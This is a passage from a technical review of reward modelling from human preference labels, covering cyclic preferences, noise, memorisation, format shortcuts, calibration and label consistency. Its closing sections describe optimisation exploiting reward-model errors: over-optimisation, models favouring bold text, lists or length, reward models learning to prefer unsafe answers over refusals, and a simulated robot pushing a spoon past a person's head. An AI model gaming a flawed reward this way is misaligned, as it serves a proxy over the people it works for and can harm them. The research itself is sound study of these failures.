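Cycles probably don't explain the gain, though. RewardBench pairs a better response with a worse one, so a single score could in principle rank every pair correctly. The training may have mattered more. The General Preference Model's loss multiplies the score by ten before applying the logistic function, while the stated Bradley–Terry loss does not, and this could change how fast the backbone learns. The 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy also varied with the design of its output layer, from 90.18% to 91.90% across 16 versions, three of which scored below Bradley–Terry.

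A second experiment tested cyclic preferences directly. UltraFeedback rates responses separately on honesty, helpfulness and two other criteria. Zhang and colleagues searched it for sets of three responses where A beats B on one criterion, B beats C on another and C beats A on a third. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the resulting preferences, while Bradley–Terry models predicted 50% to 63%. Bradley–Terry models give each response a single score, so they can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, and 63% is close to that limit.

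This result shows that the richer model can express cycles, but it gives no evidence that people have them. The four datasets held only 216 to 363 examples each, and training made 50 passes over them. The model was tested on different comparisons from the same dataset. Every set of three was selected to be a cycle, so any two of its labels determine the third. Cycles caused by rating errors would have passed the same filter, and a flexible model could have fitted them just as well.

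The larger gains may also partly reflect a preference for longer responses. In 12 comparisons, language models trained with the General Preference Model had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic benchmark, than those trained with Bradley–Terry. After an adjustment for response length, the General Preference Model versions had a lower win rate in 10 of the 12. A preference for length would be a regularity rather than noise, but extra flexibility can help a model learn unwanted regularities too.

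### Can a better representation make a single score worse?

If the pooled preferences of many people contain cycles, no single score can fit them perfectly. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a richer representation can make this problem worse, because it lets the reward model distinguish more responses and so exposes more cycles.

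They start from an exact formula. Let p be the share of people who prefer A to B, and let q be the probability that the reward model predicts. The model computes q from an embedding, the list of numbers that represents each response. Some pairs may have identical embeddings, so let p̃ be the average of p over all the pairs that the embedding can't distinguish from this one. Then

excess loss = average of KL(p, p̃) + average of KL(p̃, q),

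where KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the extra log loss from predicting q when the truth is p. The first average is the embedding loss, the cost of treating different responses as if they were the same. The other is the agreement cost, which remains when the scores don't match the averaged preferences.

Their example has three responses, and people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. This would happen if three equally large groups consistently ranked them ABC, BCA and CAB. An embedding that distinguishes all three responses preserves the cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. A coarser embedding that makes A and C identical forces their scores to be equal, although two-thirds of people prefer C.

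Refining the embedding does not reduce the loss in this example. With either embedding, the best choice is to give all three responses the same score, which gives a loss of 0.057 nats for each pair of different responses. With the coarse embedding, p̃ is 0.5 for every pair, so all of this counts as embedding loss. With the finer one, it all counts as agreement cost.

If a finer embedding keeps all the information in a coarser one, the best reward it allows is at least as good, because we can compute any reward available from the coarser embedding by ignoring the added detail. So when refinement raises the lowest possible agreement cost, it must lower the embedding loss by at least as much. Yet Dong and colleagues report that total excess loss is often lowest at an intermediate dimension, a result that needs another explanation.

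Their lower bound doesn't provide one. Combining its two parts gives

excess loss ≥ c₀ − c₁e,

where e is the average of (p − p̃)², c₀ depends on how common strong cycles are, and c₁ is always at least 22. As the embedding gets finer, e can only fall, so the bound can only rise. It has no minimum in the middle. And a rising lower bound doesn't mean that the loss itself rises. In the three-response example, with the bound's threshold set to just include this cycle, it climbs from −0.41 for an embedding that merges all three responses to 0.003 for one that separates them. The true minimum stays at 0.038 throughout. (This is lower than 0.057 because the average includes draws of a response against itself.)

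The theorem also requires that rewards never be more confident about a pair than p̃ is, which could create an intermediate optimum. Suppose people are evenly split between A and B, prefer B to C with probability 0.7, and prefer A to C with probability 0.9. An embedding that merges A and B can predict 0.8 for both against C, for an excess loss of 0.065 summed over the pairs. If the embedding separates them, the condition requires equal scores for A and B and caps their probability of beating C at 0.7. This nearly doubles the excess loss, to 0.116, although Dong and colleagues call the condition mild. Without the condition, the finer embedding could copy the 0.8 prediction.

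But their experiments don't appear to impose that condition. They used simulated preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot answers. For each embedding, they fitted one score to each group of items that the embedding couldn't distinguish, and measured the loss on the full data with no held-out set. Overfitting would have lowered that loss, so limited data can't explain a rise at higher dimensions either.

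Unfinished training seems the most likely explanation for the reward models. Finer embeddings create more groups, and gradient descent with shrinking steps may not have reached the best score for each. For DPO, Dong and colleagues averaged a fixed language model's scores within each group without refitting them, so the loss wasn't guaranteed to be the lowest possible at any dimension. Embeddings fitted to real data could also produce a rise if they weren't nested.

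A coarser embedding can still predict new preferences better when labels are scarce, but the theory doesn't cover this case because it assumes that we know the share p for every pair. With one label per pair, the observed share is always 0 or 1. If the labels for three tied responses happened to form a cycle, the measured agreement cost would be 0.69 per pair, although the true cost is zero.

### Experts for people, and experts for situations

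When people have different tastes, a natural model divides them into groups and gives each group its own scores:

P(A preferred to B) = w₁σ(r₁(A) − r₁(B)) + w₂σ(r₂(A) − r₂(B)) + …,

where w₁ is the share of people in group 1 and r₁ is that group's score. This mixture can represent a public in which half firmly want short answers and half firmly want long ones. It can also produce a cycle in the pooled preferences, as the three groups with different rankings did.

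A few random choices can look like a preference. Suppose an annotator has no preference about length and labels three pairs, each with one long and one short response, by flipping a coin. One time in four, they will choose either the longer response every time or the shorter one every time. A flexible mixture model can then put them in a group of people who care a lot about length. With ten such pairs, this pattern occurs about one time in 500. Many annotators on public comparison sites give fewer than three labels, so it is hard to distinguish their preferences from chance.

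Some expert models have no access to the annotator at all. Their router chooses the weights from the prompt or the response, as in the mixtures that Wang and colleagues trained on SHP. *PrefMoE*, a 2026 system for training simulated robots, does this with clips of movement. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, compute the score of a clip x as

r(x) = g₁(x)r₁(x) + g₂(x)r₂(x) + …,

where r₁ is the first expert's score and g₁(x) is its weight. The weights add up to 1.

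This model still gives each clip one score, so it makes the same prediction for two annotators with opposite tastes and cannot represent cyclic preferences. It can, however, represent different criteria mattering in different situations. For example, balance might matter most when comparing two clips of a stumbling robot, and speed when comparing two clips of a robot running well. But a few flipped labels on similar clips would look much like a special criterion for that situation.

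### A test with added flips

Yuan and colleagues trained reward models on about 2,000 pairs of clips labelled by a pool of 100 crowd workers, then used each model's rewards to train a robot. They measured how well the robot performed the actual task, so flipped labels could not distort that measurement.

They compared PrefMoE with PrefMMT, which is the same transformer with a single expert, and with RIME-offline, which uses three small networks that score each moment of a clip separately. During training, RIME-offline leaves out labels that the networks predict poorly and temporarily reverses the most surprising ones. The table shows average performance on six walking, running and hopping tasks, where 100 is roughly expert-level performance.

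| Model | No added flips | 30% added flips | Average drop per extra 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIME-offline | 67.3 | 59.8 | 2.5 |
| PrefMMT | 77.4 | 57.0 | 6.8 |
| PrefMoE | 84.3 | about 74 | 3.4 |

RIME-offline overtook the more expressive PrefMMT once the added flip rate reached 20%. Flipping 30% of the labels leaves 16% of their information, so the 2,000 pairs were about as informative as 320 of the originals. A large transformer had plenty of capacity to fit the noise. But RIME-offline differs from PrefMMT in both its smaller networks and its filter, so this comparison can't show which one made it more robust to the flipped labels.

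PrefMoE's result is harder to reconcile with the idea that richer models fit more noise. PrefMoE has four experts where PrefMMT has one, yet it lost half as much. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the router protects the specialists by sending pairs with corrupted labels to a general-purpose expert. This seems doubtful, because the router's only input is the clip. A random flip changes only the label, so the router can't detect it. The experts may instead have made partly different errors that cancelled when the model averaged their outputs, as may also have happened on SHP.

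Another experiment kept the number of pairs fixed and drew the labels from 10, 25, 50 or 100 annotators. PrefMoE and PrefMMT were nearly equal with 10 annotators. With more, PrefMMT declined and PrefMoE hardly changed. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to PrefMoE's experts capturing different tastes. But because the router doesn't receive annotator identities, disagreement between annotators about similar clips reaches the model in the same form as noise. Averaging away errors would explain the result equally well.

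The size of PrefMoE's advantage is also slightly uncertain. Without added flips, its reported lead over PrefMMT is 6.9 points in the main results but 10 in the discussion of the noise test. These figures come from robot-control tasks with small datasets, so they may not carry over to language models.

### Scores with a variance

Some responses divide people more than others. Most readers might mildly like a plain answer, while a sarcastic one delights some and annoys the rest. A Gaussian reward model represents this by giving each response an average score r and a standard deviation s. If people's opinions of the two responses vary independently, then

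P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function.

Suppose A's average score is 1 point higher than B's and both standard deviations are 0.5, so people prefer A with probability 0.92. Doubling both standard deviations lowers this to 0.76, as does halving the difference between the average scores or flipping 19% of the labels. Even with unlimited labels on this one pair, we could not tell whether people disagree about the responses, the responses are close in quality, or the annotators were careless.

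Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out a further ambiguity. Multiplying every average score and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all the probabilities unchanged. This only means that the scores have no natural unit. With enough comparisons, we might still learn that one response divides people twice as much as another, because divisiveness should move a response's probability of being preferred towards 0.5 against many different opponents. A response that appears in only one pair doesn't provide this evidence.

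They solve this by adding judgements of single responses. Suppose we know how often people rate a response above a low threshold of 0 and a high threshold of 1. If 84% of ratings pass the low threshold and 50% pass the high one, the average must be 1 and the standard deviation about 1. If 98% pass the low threshold and 50% still pass the high one, the average is still 1, but the standard deviation is about 0.5. Two such percentages determine the average and standard deviation for any response.

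Modelling the variance made little difference without these extra judgements, which Fang and colleagues call anchors. They trained models with a 3-billion-parameter Llama backbone on datasets with several annotators per pair. On RewardBench, the Gaussian model scored 73.2% and Bradley–Terry 71.7% after training on MultiPref, compared with 78.7% and 79.4% after training on HelpSteer3. The Gaussian models' predicted standard deviation correlated strongly with their predicted average score, which suggests it carried little separate information about disagreement.

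With anchors, RewardBench accuracy rose to 78.4–82.1% for MultiPref and 79.9–83.8% for HelpSteer3. Fang and colleagues created the anchors by splitting scores from a strong existing reward model or from DeepSeek's language models at two thresholds, rather than by asking people. The Bradley–Terry baselines didn't use these scores, so some of the gain may be knowledge copied from a stronger judge. The gains were much smaller on PPE-P, a benchmark based on human votes. With anchors from the smaller DeepSeek model, accuracy there was 58.2% after training on MultiPref, compared with 59.3% for Bradley–Terry, and 61.4% after training on HelpSteer3, compared with 60.9%.

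It's also unclear whether the variance the model learns reflects disagreement among people. Each response gets a single category from an automatic judge, with no record of how often people would rate it differently. The fitted standard deviation may therefore mostly reflect how hard the judge's score is to predict. A fairer test would train a Bradley–Terry model with the same anchors and check whether adding a variance still improved its predictions of human disagreement.

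### What anonymous labels leave undetermined

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that forced choices from anonymous annotators can't distinguish between some different causes of disagreement. Suppose people choose A over B half of the time. Everyone may be choosing at random, or half of the people may firmly prefer A and half B, or everyone may consider the responses tied or impossible to compare and choose only because the form requires it. All three cases produce the same labels, however many people we ask.

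The ambiguity remains when one response is clearly ahead. If 70% of labels favour A, each person may choose A with probability 0.7, or 70% of people may always choose A and the rest always B. Even unlimited anonymous labels for a single pair can't distinguish these cases. With one label per pair, a model has to pool similar pairs. If it then fits two groups or a large variance, that result comes from its assumptions about how those pairs are related.

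Asking the same person the same question again separates firm disagreement from random choice. If answers are independent apart from each person's lasting preference, the lasting differences between people can be measured by how much more often two people disagree with each other than one person disagrees with themselves. When people have firm preferences and are evenly split, two people disagree 50% of the time and one person never changes their answer. When everyone chooses at random, both rates are 50%. Saravanan and colleagues show that an option to abstain reveals the remaining case, in which people would prefer not to choose, but they tested this only on simulated data that met their assumptions.

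Even these answers don't show which people belong together or what they want. To fit a mixture, developers also need to know which labels came from the same annotator, and to have enough labels from each annotator to check whether a taste found in some pairs predicts that person's choices in others.

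## How can we tell whether a model has fitted preferences, noise or shortcuts?

When a reward model agrees with a training label, it may have learned something general about good answers, or it may have memorised that one label. Retraining the model without that labelled pair of answers can distinguish the two. If the retrained model still predicts the label, memorisation wasn't needed to predict it.

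Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, use this idea to measure counterfactual memorisation. For each pair, this is

(average probability of the recorded choice when the pair was in the training data) − (average probability when it was not).

If a model gives a clear, correct label a probability of 0.95 after training on it and 0.90 without training on it, the memorisation score is 0.05. A flipped label might get 0.90 and 0.10, for a score of 0.80. A pair on which people split evenly would score about 0.5 if the model memorised its label completely.

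Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same reward model, built on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, on 25 subsets of each dataset. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and left out of the other five. They left out all of a person's pairs together, so the model couldn't learn that person's tastes from their other labels.

In the first dataset, PRISM, about 1,400 people from 38 countries rated answers from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. The second dataset is the English part of Community Alignment, in which about 770 people in India and the United States picked the best of four answers, all written by one Llama model. Training ran for three passes over the data, but held-out accuracy was highest after the first. The other two passes lowered it from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment.

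### What the models memorised

Verhoeven and colleagues trained a small network to predict memorisation scores from features of each pair, and found that stronger human preferences went with more memorisation. If spare capacity went mainly to mislabelled pairs and near ties, strong preferences should have low scores, because a model could usually predict them anyway. In PRISM, a wider gap between a person's two ratings greatly raised the model's probability for pairs it had trained on. After controlling for other features, the gap made little difference on unseen pairs, except at the extremes.

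They call this a misallocation, since an ideal model would use general rules for the obvious pairs and memorise only the subtle ones. The result is less clear than this suggests, because the rating gap alone explained 36% of the variation in PRISM's training probabilities and 30% in the held-out ones. The models may therefore have predicted many strong preferences in unseen pairs by using other features that accompany them.

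The method also made this result more likely on both datasets. For PRISM, the training loss included the rating gap, using a scheme from Llama 2 that sets a larger margin when the person's preference is stronger. Community Alignment has no ratings, so Verhoeven and colleagues estimated preference strength from how often different people picked each answer to the same prompt. A weak preference in that dataset means that other people labelled the same pair the opposite way, and a model that gives each response a single score can't fit both labels, whatever its capacity.

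Still, the finding qualifies the simple account. Mislabelled pairs may change the parameters most late in training, but the model won't necessarily end up most confident about them. Near ties often involve similar responses, and a model needs some difference between two responses to give them very different scores. Also, someone who rated one answer 90 and the other 20 would probably make the same choice again, so a model that memorises that label isn't fitting noise in the strict sense.

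Other results fit the simple account well. In PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which systems had written the two answers. The reward models had learned to favour certain systems, mostly those that people also favoured. They did badly on unseen pairs in which a usually weaker system had won, but much better when such a pair was in the training data. Similarly, the models predicted that people would prefer longer answers and answers that complied with the request, and they had to memorise many of the exceptions. Some of these exceptions must be labelling mistakes, and in others the shorter answer or the weaker system's answer really was better, but the memorisation score is high in both cases.

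The evidence that models memorise annotators' traits is weaker. In Community Alignment, memorisation scores were high for people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorised this trait through their prompts and choices. But the high scores came mainly from poor predictions on unseen pairs. That would also happen if this group had different tastes or chose less consistently, even if the models hadn't learned to identify the group.

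These results are all associations, and the held-out probabilities are rough because each averages only five runs. A smaller check on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter backbone gave similar results. The larger model memorised slightly more, but its predictions on unseen pairs barely improved.

### How much capacity does the signal need?

If a few simple features can predict most preferences, a model needs little capacity to learn those preferences from the labels. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested whether a few features are enough on seven datasets. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network, to represent the difference between the embeddings of two responses as 32 numbers, of which on average four are non-zero for any pair. A language model then wrote a description of each feature, such as "uses emojis". They used the preference labels only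 to fit a logistic regression with one weight per feature.

The table uses AUC to compare this regression with a fine-tuned reward model on five of the datasets. AUC is the chance that a model gives A a higher probability of winning in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that A lost. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Dataset | 32 features | Reward model | Share of the gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
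| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit (SHP) | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| Anthropic | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

On average, the features recovered 67% of the reward model's gain. A logistic regression on the full embeddings, with 1,536 weights, recovered 77%. By the earlier formula for estimation error, fitting 33 parameters to 10,000 labels adds about 0.002 nats to the expected loss, while fitting 1,537 adds about 0.077. Most of the extra parameters therefore add very little signal relative to the noise they can fit.

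The reward model's remaining advantage can't be memorised noise, because it appears on held-out labels. Some of it probably comes from the prompt, which the 32 features ignore. On Anthropic's data, letting a linear model use interactions between prompt and response raised its AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. More backbone parameters didn't help much. On Community Alignment, the best reward model with 8 billion parameters had an accuracy of 68.7%, and the best with 3 billion had 68.6%. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, on which simple features would presumably do worse.

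A feature that is easy to interpret and predicts well may be a poor guide to quality. In SHP's Reddit data, offering anecdotes or encouragement in place of practical guidance raised a comment's predicted win rate by 10 percentage points, and informal language raised it by 7. This supports the suspicion that SHP's labels reflect more than helpfulness. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that sustainability was off topic. A reward model could learn to penalise it even when someone asks about it.

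In LMArena, refusing the user's request lowered the win rate by 31 points, often because people preferred an unsafe answer. A reward model trained on these labels scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%. After Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed refusal most strongly, a newly trained model scored 46.2%. The earlier model had evidently learned a consistent preference from those pairs, and restricting its capacity would not have removed it.

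### Why models pick up on format

Conflicting labels can make a model rely more on format. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a project that cleaned millions of preference pairs, report that reward models tended to learn superficial patterns such as text format when pairs with opposite preferences were mixed. They give no figures and describe the finding as under-studied, but it has a plausible explanation. If half of the annotators want a cautious answer and half want a bold one, a model that can't tell which group gave a label can't lower its loss by learning about caution. If 55% of labels also favour the answer with a list, learning about lists lowers the loss by about 0.005 nats, which is tiny but may be the only reduction available.

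A small number of consistent labels can have a large effect. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed every pair containing a chosen format, such as bold text, from a preference dataset. They then added a few pairs whose responses differed only in that format, always labelling the formatted one as better. After one pass of training, they tested the reward model on 200 pairs that also differed only in format. An unbiased model should choose the formatted response about half the time.

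| Biased pairs added | List chosen | Bold text chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so the smallest dose was about 100 pairs. Under the earlier break-even rule, a feature that appears in 100 pairs is worth learning if it moves the preference probability from 0.5 to 0.55. Here the feature decided the label of every pair it appeared in, and no other pair contradicted it. Even a very simple model would have learned it, so the experiment demonstrates a shortcut rather than noise fitting. Real datasets contain counterexamples, which should weaken the effect.

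A reward model can learn a strong bias from a small imbalance in its training data. FsfairX, an open reward model, trained on data in which 2.40% of the preferred responses and 1.74% of the others used bold text, yet it scored the bold version higher in 95.5% of the matched pairs. The test counts even a tiny difference in scores as a full win, so this result doesn't show that FsfairX would accept much worse content for the sake of bold text.

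Testing whether format can outweigh content requires pairs in which the worse answer looks better, such as those in the public benchmark RM-Bench. Liu and colleagues report that one 27-billion-parameter reward model was right 71.9% of the time when the answers matched in style, but only 42.1% when the worse answer had the more attractive style. In their own series, trained on the same cleaned data, the larger Llama models relied less on style. The drop was 22 points for the 1-billion-parameter model, 16 for the 3-billion one and 8.5 for the 8-billion one.

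### What held-out accuracy can't show

Most test sets have one anonymous label per pair. Saravanan and colleagues proved that such labels can look the same whether annotators choose partly at random or firmly disagree. A given model then has the same expected accuracy in both cases. A larger test set measures that accuracy more precisely but doesn't show whether the model's mismatches with the labels come from noise or disagreement.

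Held-out accuracy can still show that fitting noise has harmed a model, as it did when the extra passes lowered accuracy on PRISM. It is less reliable for detecting shortcuts, because the same shortcuts usually help predict the test labels. Suppose that in 30% of pairs the longer response is worse, but annotators choose it 80% of the time, and that all the other labels are correct. A model that always recognises the better response matches 76% of the labels. A model that always picks the longer response in those pairs, and the better response in all the others, matches 94%, so ordinary held-out accuracy ranks the worse model higher.

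On a clean test set, with labels that careful people have checked, the first model would score 100% and the second 70%. Such sets work best when the answers can be verified. Liu and colleagues let their annotators use search engines and run code, told them to prioritize objective, uncontroversial pairs, and discarded pairs they couldn't decide on. These steps make the labels more trustworthy, but they also remove many of the pairs on which noise and disagreement are hardest to separate. A good score on a clean set is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles matters of taste.

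### Looking for fitted noise directly

Preference strength allows a more direct check on the training data. If 55% of people favour one response in each of 1,000 training pairs, a model that always picks the majority's choice will match about 550 of the labels. A model that matches 950 must have fitted at least 400 of the roughly 450 labels that went against the majority. Unless the prompts reveal who is asking, nothing in the model's input predicts which pairs got those labels, so the model has fitted noise.

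The votes used to group pairs by preference strength should be separate from the training labels. Otherwise, the same random variation affects both the grouping and the test. Even with separate votes, some pairs will end up in the wrong group if each has only a few votes. For example, when people overall are evenly split on a pair, five voters will still all agree about one time in 16.

Accuracy on held-out pairs should rise with preference strength. If it stays low even on pairs where nearly everyone agrees, noise in the test labels can't be the main reason. The model may lack the right features, have learned a shortcut, or have fitted noise in other training examples that made its predictions worse in general.

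Another approach is to have new annotators relabel some of the training pairs. A model that has fitted noise will agree with the old labels more often than with the new ones. This test is more informative than comparing training accuracy with ordinary held-out accuracy, because only the labels change, whereas held-out pairs may also be harder or less familiar.

Relabelling also helps to interpret memorisation scores. If a model predicts a label only after training on it, and new annotators nearly always repeat that label, the model has probably memorised a genuine preference that it couldn't infer from other pairs. If new annotators often choose the other response, the original label was either an accident or a minority view, and only the original annotator can say which it was.

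Liu and colleagues had their own carefully checked pairs labelled again. People working without language models agreed with the checked labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Most of the 19% disagreement on objective pairs must be error, since those questions have correct answers. Agreement on subjective pairs was surprisingly only 5 points lower. The original annotators had followed written guidelines for each pair, which probably left less room for personal taste.

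Splitting the data by annotator tests whether a model has learned something specific to the people it trained on. If it has done better on random held-out pairs than on pairs from people absent from training, then it has. What it learned might be a real taste or just a habit, such as always asking about the same topic. Similarly, holding out all the answers from certain systems tests whether a model relies on which system wrote a response. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend both kinds of split.

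### Comparing predictions with vote shares

If 60% of people prefer A, a good model should give A a probability close to 0.6, and one that has memorised a single label will usually be far too confident. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried an early version of this test on 150 pairs of responses in *Beyond the Binary*. They asked three annotators to guess how many people out of ten would prefer each response, then compared the average guess with a reward model's prediction. The correlation was 0.80 when the question had one correct answer and 0.57 when it had several. The predictions missed the estimated shares by an average of 16 percentage points in the first case and 26 in the second.

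In one example, the model gave "fall" a 0.68 probability of beating "autumn" as the best season of the year. Perhaps most people would pick "fall", but few are likely to care. The sample is small and the shares are guesses, so Padmakumar and colleagues provide only rough evidence that reward models are overconfident about matters of taste.

Even a model whose probabilities are right on average can be wrong about individual pairs. If people prefer the better-liked response with probability 0.5 in half of the pairs and 0.7 in the rest, a model that always predicts 0.6 is calibrated in the usual sense, yet it misses every pair by 10 points. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, define a stricter standard. They replace the single reward model with a weighted set of reward functions, each of which votes for one response in every pair.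 The set is pairwise calibrated to within ε if the average of

(share of reward functions that prefer A − share of people who prefer A)²

is at most ε.

This takes relatively few reward functions. If we could copy the preferences of k people chosen at random, the expected squared error on a pair would be p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of the population that prefers A. This is never more than 1/(4k), whatever the size of the population, so 25 people would keep the expected squared error to at most 0.01, equivalent to missing each share by 10 percentage points. In practice, nobody can observe a person's complete preferences, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, even with one prompt and exact vote shares.

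A share based on n votes is noisy, so comparing a model's predictions with observed shares adds p(1 − p)/n to the squared error on average, where p is the true share. With five votes and p = 0.6, this adds 0.048, nearly five times the squared error of a model that is off by 10 points. Subtracting v(1 − v)/(n − 1), where v is the observed share, removes this addition on average. The correction works with as few as two independent votes per pair.

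Good calibration doesn't explain why people disagree. Halpern and colleagues assume that each person has a fixed preference, so their method treats every disagreement as a difference in taste. If annotators chose between two options at random, a set with half of its reward functions favoring each option would still match the votes perfectly.

### Do the labels express real preferences?

Training on the majority label treats disagreement as error and discards what the minority wanted. Halpern and colleagues argue that this is a mistake because people's preferences differ with background and context. *Diverging Preferences* supports their argument, reporting that annotators gave different labels for reasons such as wanting longer or shorter answers.

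Movva and colleagues provide a stronger test by checking whether a person's taste predicts their other choices. In Community Alignment, they let the effect of each feature vary between annotators. The most divisive feature was whether an answer used paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning this one taste from up to 16 of an annotator's conversations raised the AUC on their other conversations by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but random choices would not have produced it, so some of what looks like noise in the pooled labels is a stable difference between people.

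Ghafouri and colleagues draw on a long tradition of survey research to argue that many labels don't express a settled preference. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Later work suggests that people answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that they often form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

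Similar things happen when people rate AI responses. One PRISM annotator rated the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In it, a user says "Hello" and the assistant offers to help. Another annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. The second annotator may have had a real opinion each time, valuing the answer's balance at first and later finding it evasive.

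Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of the same content differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 57% reflected no real attitude and 32% reflected a preference formed on the spot. The cases were selected for inconsistency, so these percentages don't measure how common such labels are overall. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of which content could support a preference. And a rating can move by 15 points without changing which of two responses a person prefers.

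Rewording a question can reveal inconsistent ratings that exact repetition misses. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful various requests were, including some with nearly the same meaning. For these, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm and a reworded version 0. Ghafouri and colleagues report that such inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, which suggests that carelessness isn't the only cause.

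Both sides may be right about different pairs, and repeated choices can measure how much each explanation contributes. Let s be the rate at which people agree with their own earlier choices, and b the rate at which two different people agree on the same pairs. If repeated choices are independent apart from each person's lasting preferences, the share of the variation in labels that comes from stable differences between people is

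(s − b) / (1 − b).

If people agree with themselves 80% of the time and with one another 65% of the time, differences between people account for 43% of the disagreement, and variation within each person accounts for the other 57%. People who remember their earlier answers will make the self-agreement rate too high, so the repeated questions should be well separated. Rewording some of them would also show how much the answers depend on phrasing.

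For a reward model that has no information about who is asking, the distinction matters less than the debate suggests, because the best prediction is the same either way. It matters more when a developer considers giving the model extra capacity to represent individuals. That capacity can improve predictions of people's future choices if their tastes are stable, but otherwise it gives the model another way to fit noise. Ghafouri and colleagues add a middle case, in which someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that can be reasonable to train on.

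## What happens when a language model is trained on preferences that include fitted noise?

A reward model can rank nearly all held-out pairs correctly and still be a poor guide for training a language model. Held-out pairs contain ordinary responses, and most errors in their scores are small. But training searches for responses with unusually high scores, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overestimates it.

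### How optimisation selects errors

Suppose a language model writes several equally good responses to a prompt, and the reward model's score for each is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The developer keeps the highest-scoring response, a method called best-of-n sampling. Because the responses are equally good, the winner is the one with the largest positive error. That error averages 1.5 points with 10 responses, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. The winning score therefore rises as the model writes more responses, even though the quality of the chosen response stays the same.

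If quality varies too, choosing from more candidates still helps despite errors like these, but less than it would with a perfect reward model. If quality and error both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, and on average half of the winner's high score comes from quality. The best of 100 responses is then 1.8 points better than average, compared with 2.5 for a perfect reward model.

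Rare, large errors are more dangerous. For example, a reward model might learn from a few flipped labels to favour a phrase that appears in one in 1,000 responses, all of them bad, and score those responses above all others. Only 0.2% of random pairs contain such a response, so held-out accuracy falls by at most 0.2 percentage points. But picking the highest-scoring of 10 responses selects one of these bad ones 1% of the time, picking from 1,000 does so 63% of the time, and picking from 12,500 does so almost every time.

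Reinforcement learning carries out the same search gradually, by making high-scoring responses more likely. It can also reach responses that the original model would almost never have written. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the reward model's scores keep rising while true quality falls.

Distribution shift can also cause errors in the reward model. As the language model changes, its responses look less and less like the reward model's training data, and even a reward model trained on perfect labels can be badly wrong about unfamiliar responses. To measure the effect of noise separately, researchers have to repeat the same optimisation with clean and noisy labels.

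### Robots with almost perfect reward models

In 2022, Tien and colleagues added noise to the preference labels for their simulated robots. In one version, they flipped 10% of the labels at random. In another, a simulated user chose according to Bradley–Terry probabilities, so mistakes fell mostly on close pairs and only about 3% of labels were wrong. The reward models' test accuracy stayed high, but the robots trained on them performed much worse than when the labels had no errors. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse robots than reward models that had learned from less data and reached 98.5%.

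In a task where a robot feeds a person, Tien and colleagues also measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, on a scale where 0 means equivalent. On behaviour like the training data, the distance was 0.136 with noisy labels and 0.165 with clean ones. On the behaviour that robots tried while learning, it was 0.164 with noisy labels and 0.130 with clean ones. Noisy labels therefore gave a slightly better reward on the kind of data normally used for testing, but a worse one on the behaviour the robot tried. Enlarging the reward network caused the same kind of reversal. These are averages over only three runs, so the exact differences don't mean much.

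Distribution shift was clearly a large part of the problem. With error-free labels, the feeding robot's reward model reached 97.6% test accuracy, but the robot succeeded only 60% of the time. It succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and the reward model had learned to favour moving it further in that direction, even past the person's head.

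Another simulated user skipped every pair in which both robots had done badly. Skipping a pair adds no wrong labels, but this also led to far worse robots, even though test accuracy was at least as high as before. The reward model had been trained on fewer comparisons between bad behaviours. Training on more of the noisy data also appeared to make performance worse, while the share of wrong labels stayed near 3%. If random label errors were the only problem, more data should have helped to average them out. The experiments show that a little noise can do great harm in this setting, but much of that harm probably depends on gaps in the training data.

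### Noisy rewards for a language model

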